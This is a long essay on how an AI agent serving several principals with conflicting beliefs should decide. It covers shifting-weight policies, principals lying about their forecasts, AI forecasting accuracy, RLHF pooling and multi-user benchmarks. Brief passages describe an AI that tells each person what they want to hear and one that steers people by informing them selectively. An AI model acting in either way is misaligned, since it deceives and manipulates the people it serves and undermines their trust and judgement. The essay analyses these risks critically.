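Desai and colleagues adapted FrozenLake, a simple game from OpenAI Gym's collection of test environments for learning algorithms. An agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid and earns a reward when it reaches a goal square. Every move works in one version of the game, while in the other the ice is slippery and each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for.

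The adapted grid has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery. The agent always sees which square it is on, so the only hidden fact is how the imaginary coin landed, which determines both how the ice behaves and which goal counts.

The agent's best move depends on its square and on the two priority weights. The weights can take any value, so no table could list every case. The agent therefore used point-based value iteration, an approximate method that computes good plans for a sample of cases (331 here) and uses them for the rest.

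In the first run, every move really did work. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but after eight successful moves it turned down towards goal 1. Principal 1 gives each success a probability of 1 and principal 2 gives it 0.8, so eight successes multiply the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's by

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17.$$

Had the weights started equal, principal 1 would by then have had 86% of the total.

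The paper's main text doesn't give the starting weights, but they may well have favoured principal 2. With equal weights and equally accessible goals, a single success would have led the agent to favour goal 1. If the goals were equally easy to reach when the agent turned, principal 2 must have started with between 83% and 86% of the weight. Alternatively, goal 2 may have been easier to reach, or the first few moves may have led towards both goals.

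In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this zero probability, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

To find out how each run looked to the losing principal, Desai and colleagues started 100 simulated runs from every position the agent passed through, using the weights at that point. The simulated ice behaved as the losing principal believed it did. They used the average reward as that principal's forecast. In the first run, principal 2's forecast stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second, principal 1's forecast collapsed after one move.

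Principal 2's forecast stayed high for so long partly because principal 2 kept expecting a slip, which would have moved all the weight to principal 2. This hope would have been reasonable even after the turn. If goal 1 was three moves away, principal 2 would have expected a slip before the agent reached it with 49% probability.

The experiment shows that a computer can find a policy of this kind for a small problem, and that the shift in weights can send an agent to a different goal within a dozen moves. It isn't independent evidence for the theorem, because the agent was built to solve the imaginary problem from the proof. We also can't infer from two runs on a small grid how often principals would lose in a realistic task, or whether real people would put up with it.

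NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. One reviewer pointed out that the problem has very few states and objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the agent plans from two models it already has and learns nothing from rewards. No larger version of the experiment seems to have appeared since.

### Certain and wrong

In the two runs, each successful move reduces principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by a fifth, so no number of successes can bring it to zero. But a single slip permanently reduces principal 1's weight to zero.

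The result would have been very different if principal 1 had given slipping even a 1% chance. A slip would then divide the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 20, and each success would multiply it by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, so about fourteen successes would make up for one slip.

Because principal 1 is certain that the agent won't slip, principal 1 would beforehand give up every benefit in the case where it does for the smallest gain elsewhere. After a slip, the agent therefore has no reason to help principal 1, even when helping would not harm principal 2. If the agent could visit goal 1 on the way to goal 2 without any loss to principal 2, the recursion would allow the detour but not require it.

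People often say they are certain when they mean they are fairly sure. Under this kind of policy, they could lose all their influence as a result, so whoever sets up the agent would be wise to question any probability of exactly zero.

### Why the loser might leave

Both principals know the policy, so the loser can leave before the agent turns. Principal 2 could count the successful moves and pull out after the seventh. Desai and colleagues worry that parties who no longer expect much from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation.

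In the daily cakes example, where Alice and Bob each give their own colour a 60% chance, it can become rational for Bob to leave. Suppose the first six cakes are red and only four are left. Even if all four are green, red will still be two ahead, and the robot shares only when the lead is one or none, so Bob will get nothing. If he can cancel the arrangement, and they will then halve each remaining cake, leaving is worth 4 × 20 = 80 to him and staying is worth nothing.

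If many cakes remain, Bob may prefer to stay, because he holds stubbornly to his beliefs even while he is losing. He expects red's lead to shrink by 0.2 a day, so he expects to wait 25 days for his next half a cake and then to get whole cakes most of the time.

Alice and Bob will not both agree to change the policy. After any history that both thought possible, the rest of the policy still maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, using the new weights. If both weights are positive, any change that one of them likes will therefore hurt the other. There is still a risk that one of them will leave without the other's agreement.

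For a single cake, we can work out how much this danger costs. Suppose Alice is again 90% sure of red and Bob 90% sure of green. Once they have seen the colour, either of them can cancel the robot's decision and fall back on something worth $d$ to each of them. To stop the loser from cancelling, the robot has to offer the loser an expected utility of at least $d$. The cheapest way is to split the cake with probability $d/20$ and otherwise give all of it to the winner, who then expects $30 - d/2$. Before seeing the cake, each of them expects

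$$0.9\,(30 - d/2) + 0.1\,d = 27 - 0.35\,d.$$

If cancelling would leave them with nothing, they can have the full 27. If $d$ is 10, they can have 23.5. If either of them can always insist on cutting the cake in half, $d$ is 20 and the bet is worth no more than sharing.

So only principals who can bind themselves can use the policy that is best at the start. Critch and Russell acknowledge this in their conclusion. They hope that making the bets in a contract explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case in which principals keep some control over the agent.

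A court or a deposit could perhaps hold the loser to the deal when a couple shares a household robot, but two nations sharing a powerful AI system have no court above them that could reliably do so. The more powerful the system, the more reason the nation whose weight is shrinking would also have to switch it off.

### Limiting how far the weights can drift

A similar commitment problem arises when principals agree about the facts but differ in how much they care about the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. If the agent adds the two up, its best plan is to play today and then work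 forever, which is worth 3.2, compared with 3.0 for working forever. But if it repeats the calculation tomorrow with the same weights, it will again decide to play that day and work later. It ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.0.

To keep to its plan, the agent has to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, and the agent works as planned. Pitis proves that when discount factors differ, an agent can satisfy both Pareto indifference and consistency over time only if its weights depend on the past in this way. In the Berkeley theorem, the agent multiplies the weights by probabilities instead, and the planner in Blume and Easley's models of markets multiplies them by both discount factors and probabilities.

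Pitis is uneasy about the result, because an agent that never departs from its first plan keeps following its first-day preferences forever. He proposes two compromises. One resets the weights every $N$ steps. The other, *historical discounting*, moves the weights slightly back towards their starting values at every step. In one of his examples, the agent's taste for play changes over the first ten days, and it comes to prefer a day of play every ten days. A version that keeps 98% of the accumulated weights at each step eventually adopts the new pattern, and still scores 3.198 out of a possible 3.2 when judged by its first-day preferences.

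Pitis designed these compromises for differences in patience, but a reset would also give a principal with a poor forecasting record a way back. With the daily cakes, it would also remove nearly all the gain that each principal expects over always sharing. Suppose the robot restores equal weights after every second cake. It always splits the first cake of each pair, so nobody misses out twice in a row. But each principal then expects 20 from the first cake and 20.4 from the second, an average of 20.2, compared with 20 from always sharing. Without resets, each expects close to 30 per cake in the long run, but nearly all of that gain comes from long stretches in which one of them gets nothing.

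### Choosing a policy in the first place

In 2017, Critch listed six open problems in what he thought was order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. The first is that principals have *outside options*. If Bob can get half a cake elsewhere, which is worth 20 to him, he won't agree to a policy worth less. He would therefore reject the Pareto-optimal policy that gives Alice a red cake and splits a green one, because he values that policy at only 18. An outside option at the start limits which policies the principals will sign. If they can also withdraw later, that limits what the agent can do at every later step.

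The second problem is that the weights don't always single out a policy. When Alice's initial weight is exactly 4.5 times Bob's, the policy just mentioned (29 for Alice and 18 for Bob) has the same weighted sum as the one that gives each of them 27:

$$4.5 \times 29 + 18 = 4.5 \times 27 + 27 = 148.5.$$

Every random mixture of the two policies also has this sum. If Alice and Bob settled on 28 for her and 22.5 for him, following the recursion would not ensure those figures. The robot would have to toss a coin between the two policies at the start. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly, so that the edge of the region of possible policies curves and each point on it has its own weights.

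None of this determines which point is fair. Critch looks to bargaining theory, which John Nash founded in 1950, for an answer. Another NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

The third problem is that principals may want to trade information, while the theorem assumes they have already finished doing so. Suppose Bob is confident that the cake will be green because he has seen the baker's order. If Alice knew this, she would want to know what he saw rather than bet against him, and might give up some of her weight to find out. Critch would like a procedure for such exchanges. One idea is for each principal to state what they would believe in response to every belief the other might hold, and then to look for a pair of beliefs in which each is the stated response to the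 other. There may be more than one such pair, and it isn't clear how to choose between them.

The fourth is that hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, let alone a probability for everything a robot might observe. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a robot starts out unsure what a person wants and infers it from their behaviour, and the person can act in ways that teach the robot. Critch thinks a full account of negotiation would have to allow for this, and that machines should probably learn people's beliefs too. That is harder than learning utilities alone, because a bet can reflect either beliefs or needs, as Ann and Bill's trade over the oil price did.

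The last of the six is about the agent itself. A POMDP separates the agent cleanly from its environment, but others may be able to copy or simulate an AI system. Critch warns that principals who ignore this could unwittingly give their agent a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

### A profitable lie

The fifth problem is that principals may be dishonest. Critch mentions that Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal so that Bob offers her more weight, and that principals might also misstate their beliefs. The cake example shows that a principal can gain by lying about a belief.

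Alice and Bob start with equal weights. She is 90% sure of red and he is 90% sure of green, but she tells the robot that she thinks each colour is equally likely. After a red cake, the ratio of her weight to his is 0.5 to 0.1, and the robot still gives her the whole cake. After a green cake, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. Splitting the cake is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, slightly more than the 27 from giving Bob everything, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she told the truth. Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

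Her report works like dividing 100 points between the colours. If Bob is honest, any report above 20% wins her a red cake, so an honest report of 90% wastes most of her points. If she reports between 20% and 55%, she leaves enough points on green to win half a cake there too.

Bob can do the same, of course. In each cell below, Alice's expected utility comes first, and both figures use their real beliefs:

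| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice does better by reporting 50% whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both lie this way, their reports match, so the robot splits every cake and they lose the gain from betting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

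The shifting weights give principals some reason to report honestly, but they don't eliminate cheating. The reviewer who objected to the name "reinforcement learning" had thought they would, because principals benefit from supplying a model that predicts well. An honest report does maximise Alice's expected value of the logarithm of the ratio between her weight and Bob's. But Alice wants cake, and the amount she gets doesn't rise in proportion to that logarithm, so she may still gain by cheating.

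Later work has concentrated on lies about *preferences*. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people perform a task, infers what they want, and then acts for all of them. They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. It implies that if each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the robot's rule must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds of rule: those that let one person choose and those that allow only two outcomes. (The theorem applies when people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations.)

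They also tested a common inference method on a five-by-six grid, with two people who each demonstrated one route. When the two wanted similar things, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When they wanted different things, a computer search found a misleading route that served the second person better.

In a second paper, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose a remedy in which the robot learns from real work whose results people keep, so that anyone who gives a misleading demonstration ends up with a worse result from it. In a vote with three people and three options, a voter has a reason to vote strategically under a third of the possible utility functions. The share falls to a ninth if people care as much about the direct result of their own demonstration as about what the robot does afterwards.

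Both papers assume everyone has the same model of how the world works, so neither covers Alice's lie. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) allows beliefs to differ but reverses the roles, with AI agents as the participants. These agents have private information and report to a central mechanism that coordinates their actions.

One could adapt the remedy to beliefs by penalising Alice for bad forecasts. Suppose she loses $k$ times the squared difference between her reported probability of red and the result, counting red as 1 and green as 0. Her expected penalty is then lowest when she reports honestly, and reporting 55% instead of 90% adds $0.35^2 k$, or about $0.12k$, to it. If Bob is honest, the lie gains her 2, so a $k$ of about 16 is enough to deter it. Her expected penalty when honest would then be about 1.5, which still leaves her better off than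 sharing.

But if Bob reports 50%, Alice can gain 2 with a much smaller lie, by reporting 75%. To deter that, $k$ has to be about 89, and an honest Alice would expect a penalty of 8. Even if both were honest, each would be left with 27 − 8 = 19, less than they would get by sharing. They could give the penalties to each other, and each would then expect a net gain because each expects the other to forecast badly, but that would be another bet, with stakes larger than the cake.

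## Which beliefs an AI serving several people should use

Alice can gain by lying about the cake only because the robot acts on what she tells it. The robot could instead use its own forecast, blend her forecast with Bob's, or tell both of them what it knows and ask again. The choice depends on how much an agreement is worth when it rests on opposite beliefs.

Critch and Russell look for policies that are Pareto-optimal when each principal judges them by their own beliefs. Critch's reason is practical, since people who don't find a shared system attractive enough will get separate ones. Mongin denies that such agreement binds anyone when it rests on conflicting beliefs and values. Both views can be right, because principals' willingness to sign a policy may not show that it is good for them.

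A lot then depends on who chooses the policy. If two nations negotiate, understand the bet and sign it, they have made a decision, and Mongin grants decisions an authority that he denies to shared preferences. But most people who share an assistant never negotiate, so a developer who picks the rule for them can't justify it by appealing to a contract between them.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment appeals to Harsanyi's theorem, with Critch and Russell given as an example. Critch and Russell's paper shows that Harsanyi's fixed weights fail when principals have different beliefs, so the appeal works only for principals who agree about the facts.

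### The cake under each rule

Alice is again 90% sure that the single cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and they start with equal weights. In the middle columns, Alice's utility comes first:

| Rule | Red cake | Green cake | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each principal's own belief, shifting weights | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 |
| The robot's own belief, equal fixed weights | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 |
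| A pool of both beliefs, equal fixed weights | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| Inform them first, and both settle on 50% | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 |

The bet gives them 30 in total and the split gives them 40, so with equal fixed weights the robot splits the cake whatever it believes about the colour.

The no-betting test ranks neither the bet nor the split above the other. No shared belief favours the bet for both people, and neither person prefers the split. A robot with no other rule could not choose between them.

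If Alice and Bob both come to think that red is 50% likely, the bet is worth 15 to each and both prefer to split the cake. If they settle on 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, so only Alice still wants it. A robot using the weight-shifting rule would split the cake in both cases, because principals who share a belief keep their starting weights. The rules give different results here only while Alice and Bob disagree about the colour.

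The cake can't distinguish the robot's own belief from a pooled one, but the siblings' house can. Suppose Ruth and Tom have an AI trustee that has studied the city's finances and puts the chance of a station at 75%. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Rule | Keep | Sell | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sibling's own belief (60% and 30%) | 6 + 3 = 9 | 11 | Sell |
| The trustee's belief (75%) | 15 | 11 | Keep |
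| The average of the siblings' beliefs (45%) | 9 | 11 | Sell |
| Inform them first, and both accept 75% | 15 | 11 | Keep |

Two of the rules lead to keeping the house, but only one of them overrules Tom. That happens when the trustee simply acts on its own 75% forecast, which he rejects. If he has instead looked at the evidence and accepted the figure, he also prefers to keep the house, by 7.5 to 7.

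Information won't always resolve the disagreement. Even if both siblings had agreed on 60%, Tom would still want to sell, and the trustee would have to weigh his needs against Ruth's.

### Following each person's own beliefs

The best argument for this option is that people will accept it. Critch and Russell list shared products that might replace individual ones: an office assistant that a team controls, a family's household robots, and a security system that several companies or nations share. People will switch to these only if they expect to do at least as well as they would alone.

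Suppose Alice and Bob each expect 22 from having a robot of their own. Neither will want a shared robot that always splits the cake, because it would give each of them only 20. Both will want a shared robot that settles their bet, since each expects 27 from it. But under any belief they might share, the bet is worth 30 to them in total and separate robots are worth 44, so a neutral adviser would tell them to have separate robots.

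This kind of inducement makes sense if separate systems have drawbacks that the principals have overlooked. Critch and Russell worry about such drawbacks, since nations racing to build rival military systems would each have less time to make their own safe. If rivalry would reduce the value of separate robots by 10 each for Alice and Bob, and neither had counted this, the robots would be worth only 24 in total. The bet would then be the better of the two arrangements they are willing to accept, though still worse than the split they both refuse.

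The option also respects people's judgement, in that no one's forecast overrides anyone else's. But it doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, even when the AI knows better, as with Bob's lunch in the rain.

It can also be manipulated. Principals can misreport their beliefs, and they may be able to interfere with what the agent sees. The theorem assumes that principals only predict the agent's observations, but Critch and Russell note that real principals usually go on living in their agents' environments. If Alice can reach the kitchen first with red food colouring, and Bob hasn't allowed for that, she is sure to get the whole cake. With equal fixed weights, the trick would gain her nothing. A government that had bet on a neighbour breaking a treaty would have a similar reason to provoke that neighbour.

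The strongest objection is still Mongin's. The policy satisfies everyone in advance only because at least one of them is wrong, and whoever turns out to be wrong bears the loss. That is fair to adults who knew what they were agreeing to, but much harder to defend as a default setting for people who have never heard of the policy.

### Using the AI's own forecast

An AI that used its own beliefs would have one coherent view of the world, and no principal could gain by misreporting a forecast. This is attractive only if the AI forecasts well, and the evidence that AIs do so became much stronger in 2026.

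ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. A test comparing the accuracy of the top system, made by a company called Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. This means the test found no significant difference, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events and require judgement as well as data.

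Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these systems keep improving while the human figures come from a single round of forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since superforecasting is its business, but the Institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and has planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Contests with live opponents avoid this problem. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a contest described in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points in the second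 quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Ruth and Tom are not professionals, so the relevant gap is probably wider. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. An AI that forecasts as well as superforecasters should therefore do better than most of its users on public questions. But users may know things that no AI can look up, such as what a friend at city hall told them last week.

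The AI should also consider other forecasts. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models predict all 104 matches of the tournament. None beat the betting market's Brier score, which measures the squared error of probabilities, and all four lost money betting against the market. The models also picked the same favourite in 92% of matches. Some matches have an obvious favourite, so that figure doesn't prove that the models share blind spots. If they do, a second AI will often repeat the first one's mistake.

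Decisions often require conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election winner would affect the chance of a market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes these from ordinary forecasts, such as who will win the election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average smart person.

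An ordinary forecast is enough for the siblings' house, because their decision won't affect whether the city opens the station. The people of L need more than that, because they need to know what would happen to their country if someone built Mongin's bridge. Even a forecast conditional on the bridge being built could mislead them. Poor countries that build such bridges might already be opening up to trade, so traditional crafts might disappear after a bridge opens without the bridge being the cause.

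Even an AI that forecasts well can disagree with the person it serves about what to do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that an AI that learns only a person's tastes and acts on its own beliefs may choose differently from that person even when their tastes match. If Tom owned the house alone, a trustee that put the probability at 75% would keep it for him while he wanted to sell. He could tell it to sell anyway, but when the siblings want different things, they cannot give it a joint instruction.

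Mongin's argument doesn't support this option either, since under it the observer may not bring in considerations of its own. The strongest objection is that anyone who can influence what the AI believes about the station can decide what happens to the house. A nation would have good reason to refuse to share such a system with a rival if it suspected that the rival's engineers had shaped the system's beliefs.

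### Pooling the principals' beliefs

Pooling the principals' beliefs avoids depending on the AI's opinion and gives every principal a say about the facts. It suits cases where the AI knows no more than the principals do and can't consult them again before acting.

The pool's accuracy depends on who is in it. In Wilson's contest, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The result comes from bots rather than family members, but it shows that adding forecasters can make a pool worse. A trustee could give more weight to the sibling with the better record, though equal owners may object.

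Pooling also gives people a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights, the trustee averages the siblings' reports and keeps the house if the result is above 55%. Their honest reports average 45%, so it sells. If Ruth reports more than 80% while Tom is honest, the average passes 55% and she gets the decision she wants. Tom can prevent this by reporting less than 10%, which keeps the average below 55% even if Ruth reports 100%. Once both exaggerate, the trustee can learn very little about the station from the average.

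The strongest objection to averaging the principals' probabilities is that an average discards the evidence behind each number. In the urn example, two honest reports of 10% together implied certainty. An AI that can talk to each principal at length can instead ask what each has seen and combine that evidence. It then has little more to do to inform the principals themselves.

### Informing people first

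Under this option, the AI asks everyone what they expect and why, shares their evidence along with its own, and asks again. This doesn't overrule anyone, and any agreement that remains afterward is less likely to be spurious.

The best evidence that an AI can help groups in this way comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants give their opinions on a question, and the system drafts a group statement, then revises it in response to their criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the findings. The system outperformed human mediators at finding common ground, the revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave too much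 weight to the minority.

These results are encouraging, but they don't directly answer Mongin. A group can become less divided because people's forecasts have converged or because their aims have. People may also approve a statement for opposite reasons, as everyone in L would if it called for the bridge. To guard against this, a mediator would have to ask people what they expect to happen as well as whether they like the text.

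A second limit is human attention. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can synthesise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. Its subtitle, "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives", suggests one possible solution, but delegation brings back the problem of whose beliefs to use. If Tom's and Ruth's representatives each argue for their sibling's needs but rely on their own forecasts about the station, the factual disagreement may disappear even though neither sibling has changed their mind.

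An AI could also tell each person what they want to hear. It might agree with Ruth that 60% sounds right and then agree with Tom about 30%, leaving each more confident than before. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) sets out conditions that would rule this out. A system shouldn't mirror a contested view back to the user, it should be able to maintain its own view under pressure, and when it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or only to please them.

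An AI that informs people selectively is more worrying. If it can raise both siblings' estimates above 70%, both will want to keep the house, and if it can lower both below 40%, both will want to sell. Either agreement would look genuine because the siblings would be acting on a shared belief. An AI that steered them this way would have to hide less than one that overruled them. The siblings can partly protect themselves by checking the evidence with someone else and comparing the AI's earlier forecasts with what happened.

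Principals may not want the information. If the robot looks up the cake's colour and announces it before Alice and Bob sign anything, they can't bet and each gets 20, whereas each expects 27 if they sign first. So both have a reason to ask the robot to keep quiet until they have signed. A robot that considers only their preferences would agree, but one that sides with Mongin could reasonably tell them the colour before they sign, because under any forecast they might share, at least one of them would do better by splitting the cake.

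Some disagreements will survive all of this, and Critch and Russell's theorem applies to those. The AI has to fall back on one of the other options, but by then it knows that the disagreement is real, and the principals know what they are betting on.

### When preference data hides a disagreement

Developers can run into the same problem without meaning to act for a group. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a *reward model*, which assigns each answer a score that predicts those choices. The developer then trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) explains that the standard method pools everyone's judgements and fits a single score.

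Two raters, Lena and Omar, are judging answers about an allergy drug that might affect appetite. Answer A recommends the drug and answer B advises against it. Lena wants to eat less and is 80% sure that the drug suppresses appetite. Omar is underweight, wants to eat more and is 80% sure that the drug increases appetite. If each values the effect they want at 1, the opposite effect at −1 and not taking the drug at 0, each expects a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from taking it, so both choose answer A.

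A common form of reward model assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Suppose half the raters are like Lena and half are like Omar. Each expects a gain of 0.6 and, with this much randomness in their choices, picks A about 65% of the time. The fitted score for A is then 0.6 higher than for B, just as it would be if all the raters knew they would gain 0.6 from the drug. But if the drug has the same effect on everybody, half the raters gain 1 from it and half lose 1, so the average gain is zero.

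If everyone then reads a leaflet showing that the drug suppresses appetite in 95% of cases, people like Lena expect 0.9 from the drug and choose A 71% of the time, while people like Omar expect −0.9 and choose A 29% of the time. A wins half the comparisons, and its advantage in the score disappears. The raters' aims are the same as before, but the conflict between those aims now shows in their choices.

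Collecting more ratings without the leaflet wouldn't help. As with the siblings' two contracts, the expected gain is a belief multiplied by a value. Lena's is 0.6 × 1 and Omar's is −0.6 × −1. Both equal 0.6, so a developer couldn't tell the two raters apart from any number of comparisons between A and B. The developer could distinguish them by also asking each rater how likely they think suppression is, or whether they would like a drug that is certain to cause it.

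*Hidden Consensus* cites methods designed for raters with different preferences, such as MaxMin-RLHF. But a method that grouped people by their choices would put Lena and Omar together on this question, and might separate them only if they disagreed about other answers.

Other researchers have tried to infer beliefs and goals from the same behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two examples. Gong and Zhang (2020) assume that people may be wrong about how the world responds to actions, and infer both those beliefs and what people want. Marklund and Roy (2024) aim to separate people's goals from the same kind of beliefs, which may be incorrect. Such a method could in principle distinguish Lena from Omar, provided that the data included some choices whose results they both predict correctly.

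### Telling forecasts from aims

*Pluralistic alignment* is the study of how AI systems should serve people whose values differ. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes its subject as disagreement that no appeal to facts can resolve, because people disagree partly about which facts matter. The siblings have this kind of disagreement if they agree on a 60% chance of a station and still want different things. If better evidence would settle their dispute, the description doesn't fit, and an assistant that treated every dispute as a clash of values would never look for that evidence.

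Some recent systems try to identify the source of a disagreement. *TruthSplit* (2026) uses language models to sort disagreements into conflicts of values, different definitions, gaps in assumptions, and different priorities among shared values. It also traces each side's reasoning from core values through beliefs and interpretation to a conclusion, and marks the steps where they diverge. This could show the siblings that they disagree about the station. However, the "assumption gaps" category is too broad for this purpose because it covers both empirical and normative assumptions, and a forecast can settle only the empirical ones.

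*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents. It classifies a case by whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether their written reasoning is similar:

| | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasoning | Convergent agreement | Convergent disagreement |
| Dissimilar reasoning | Divergent agreement | Divergent disagreement |

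A controller can respond differently to each of the four cases. Spurious unanimity would usually count as divergent agreement, so the controller could flag it, while a simple vote would not.

But dissimilar reasons don't always conflict. If one person expects rain because of the barometer and another because of the satellite picture, their agreement is stronger because it rests on two sources. By contrast, Ruth and Tom's reasons for wanting contract $a$ contradict each other. A similarity score could be low in both cases, so the controller would also have to check whether the reasons can all be true at once.

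The paper focuses mainly on convergent disagreement, which it treats as a likely sign that the agents weigh values differently. That is plausible, but small differences in probability can produce the same pattern. Suppose two people both value the good house at 10, the run-down one at 0 and the cash at 5, and both rely on the same newspaper article. If one concludes that there is a 55% chance of a station and the other 45%, the first keeps the house and the second sells.

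### Assistants with several users

Researchers have begun to test AI assistants that serve several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes three scenarios. In the first, users give conflicting instructions, and the model has to recognise each user's role and authority to decide which to accept. In the second, it has to control access to a sensitive resource. In the third, it schedules a meeting for people with different availability, asking for missing details and negotiating a time without inventing anyone's preferences.

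*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests 13 leading models on 75 tasks in which an agent works for one principal while talking to someone else, such as a vendor, whose interests may differ. The agent has to stay loyal to its principal under pressure and avoid leaking what the principal told it, without refusing the principal's reasonable requests.

These tasks are about authority, access, scheduling and loyalty. None of them involves two users who are equally entitled to instruct the assistant but expect different things to happen. Differences in authority can also remove the need to decide whose beliefs to use. If Tom were the sole executor of the estate, an assistant that followed roles would sell the house whatever anyone thought about the station.

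The siblings' contracts would make a simple test of the missing case. In separate conversations, Ruth and Tom each tell the assistant what they expect and what they need, and each asks for contract $a$. The assistant may sign $a$, sign $b$ with the small bonus, or ask permission to tell each sibling what the other expects. A tester could then repeat the conversations with both siblings at 60%, where Ruth still wants $a$ but Tom prefers $b$, and see whether the assistant notices that they no longer agree.
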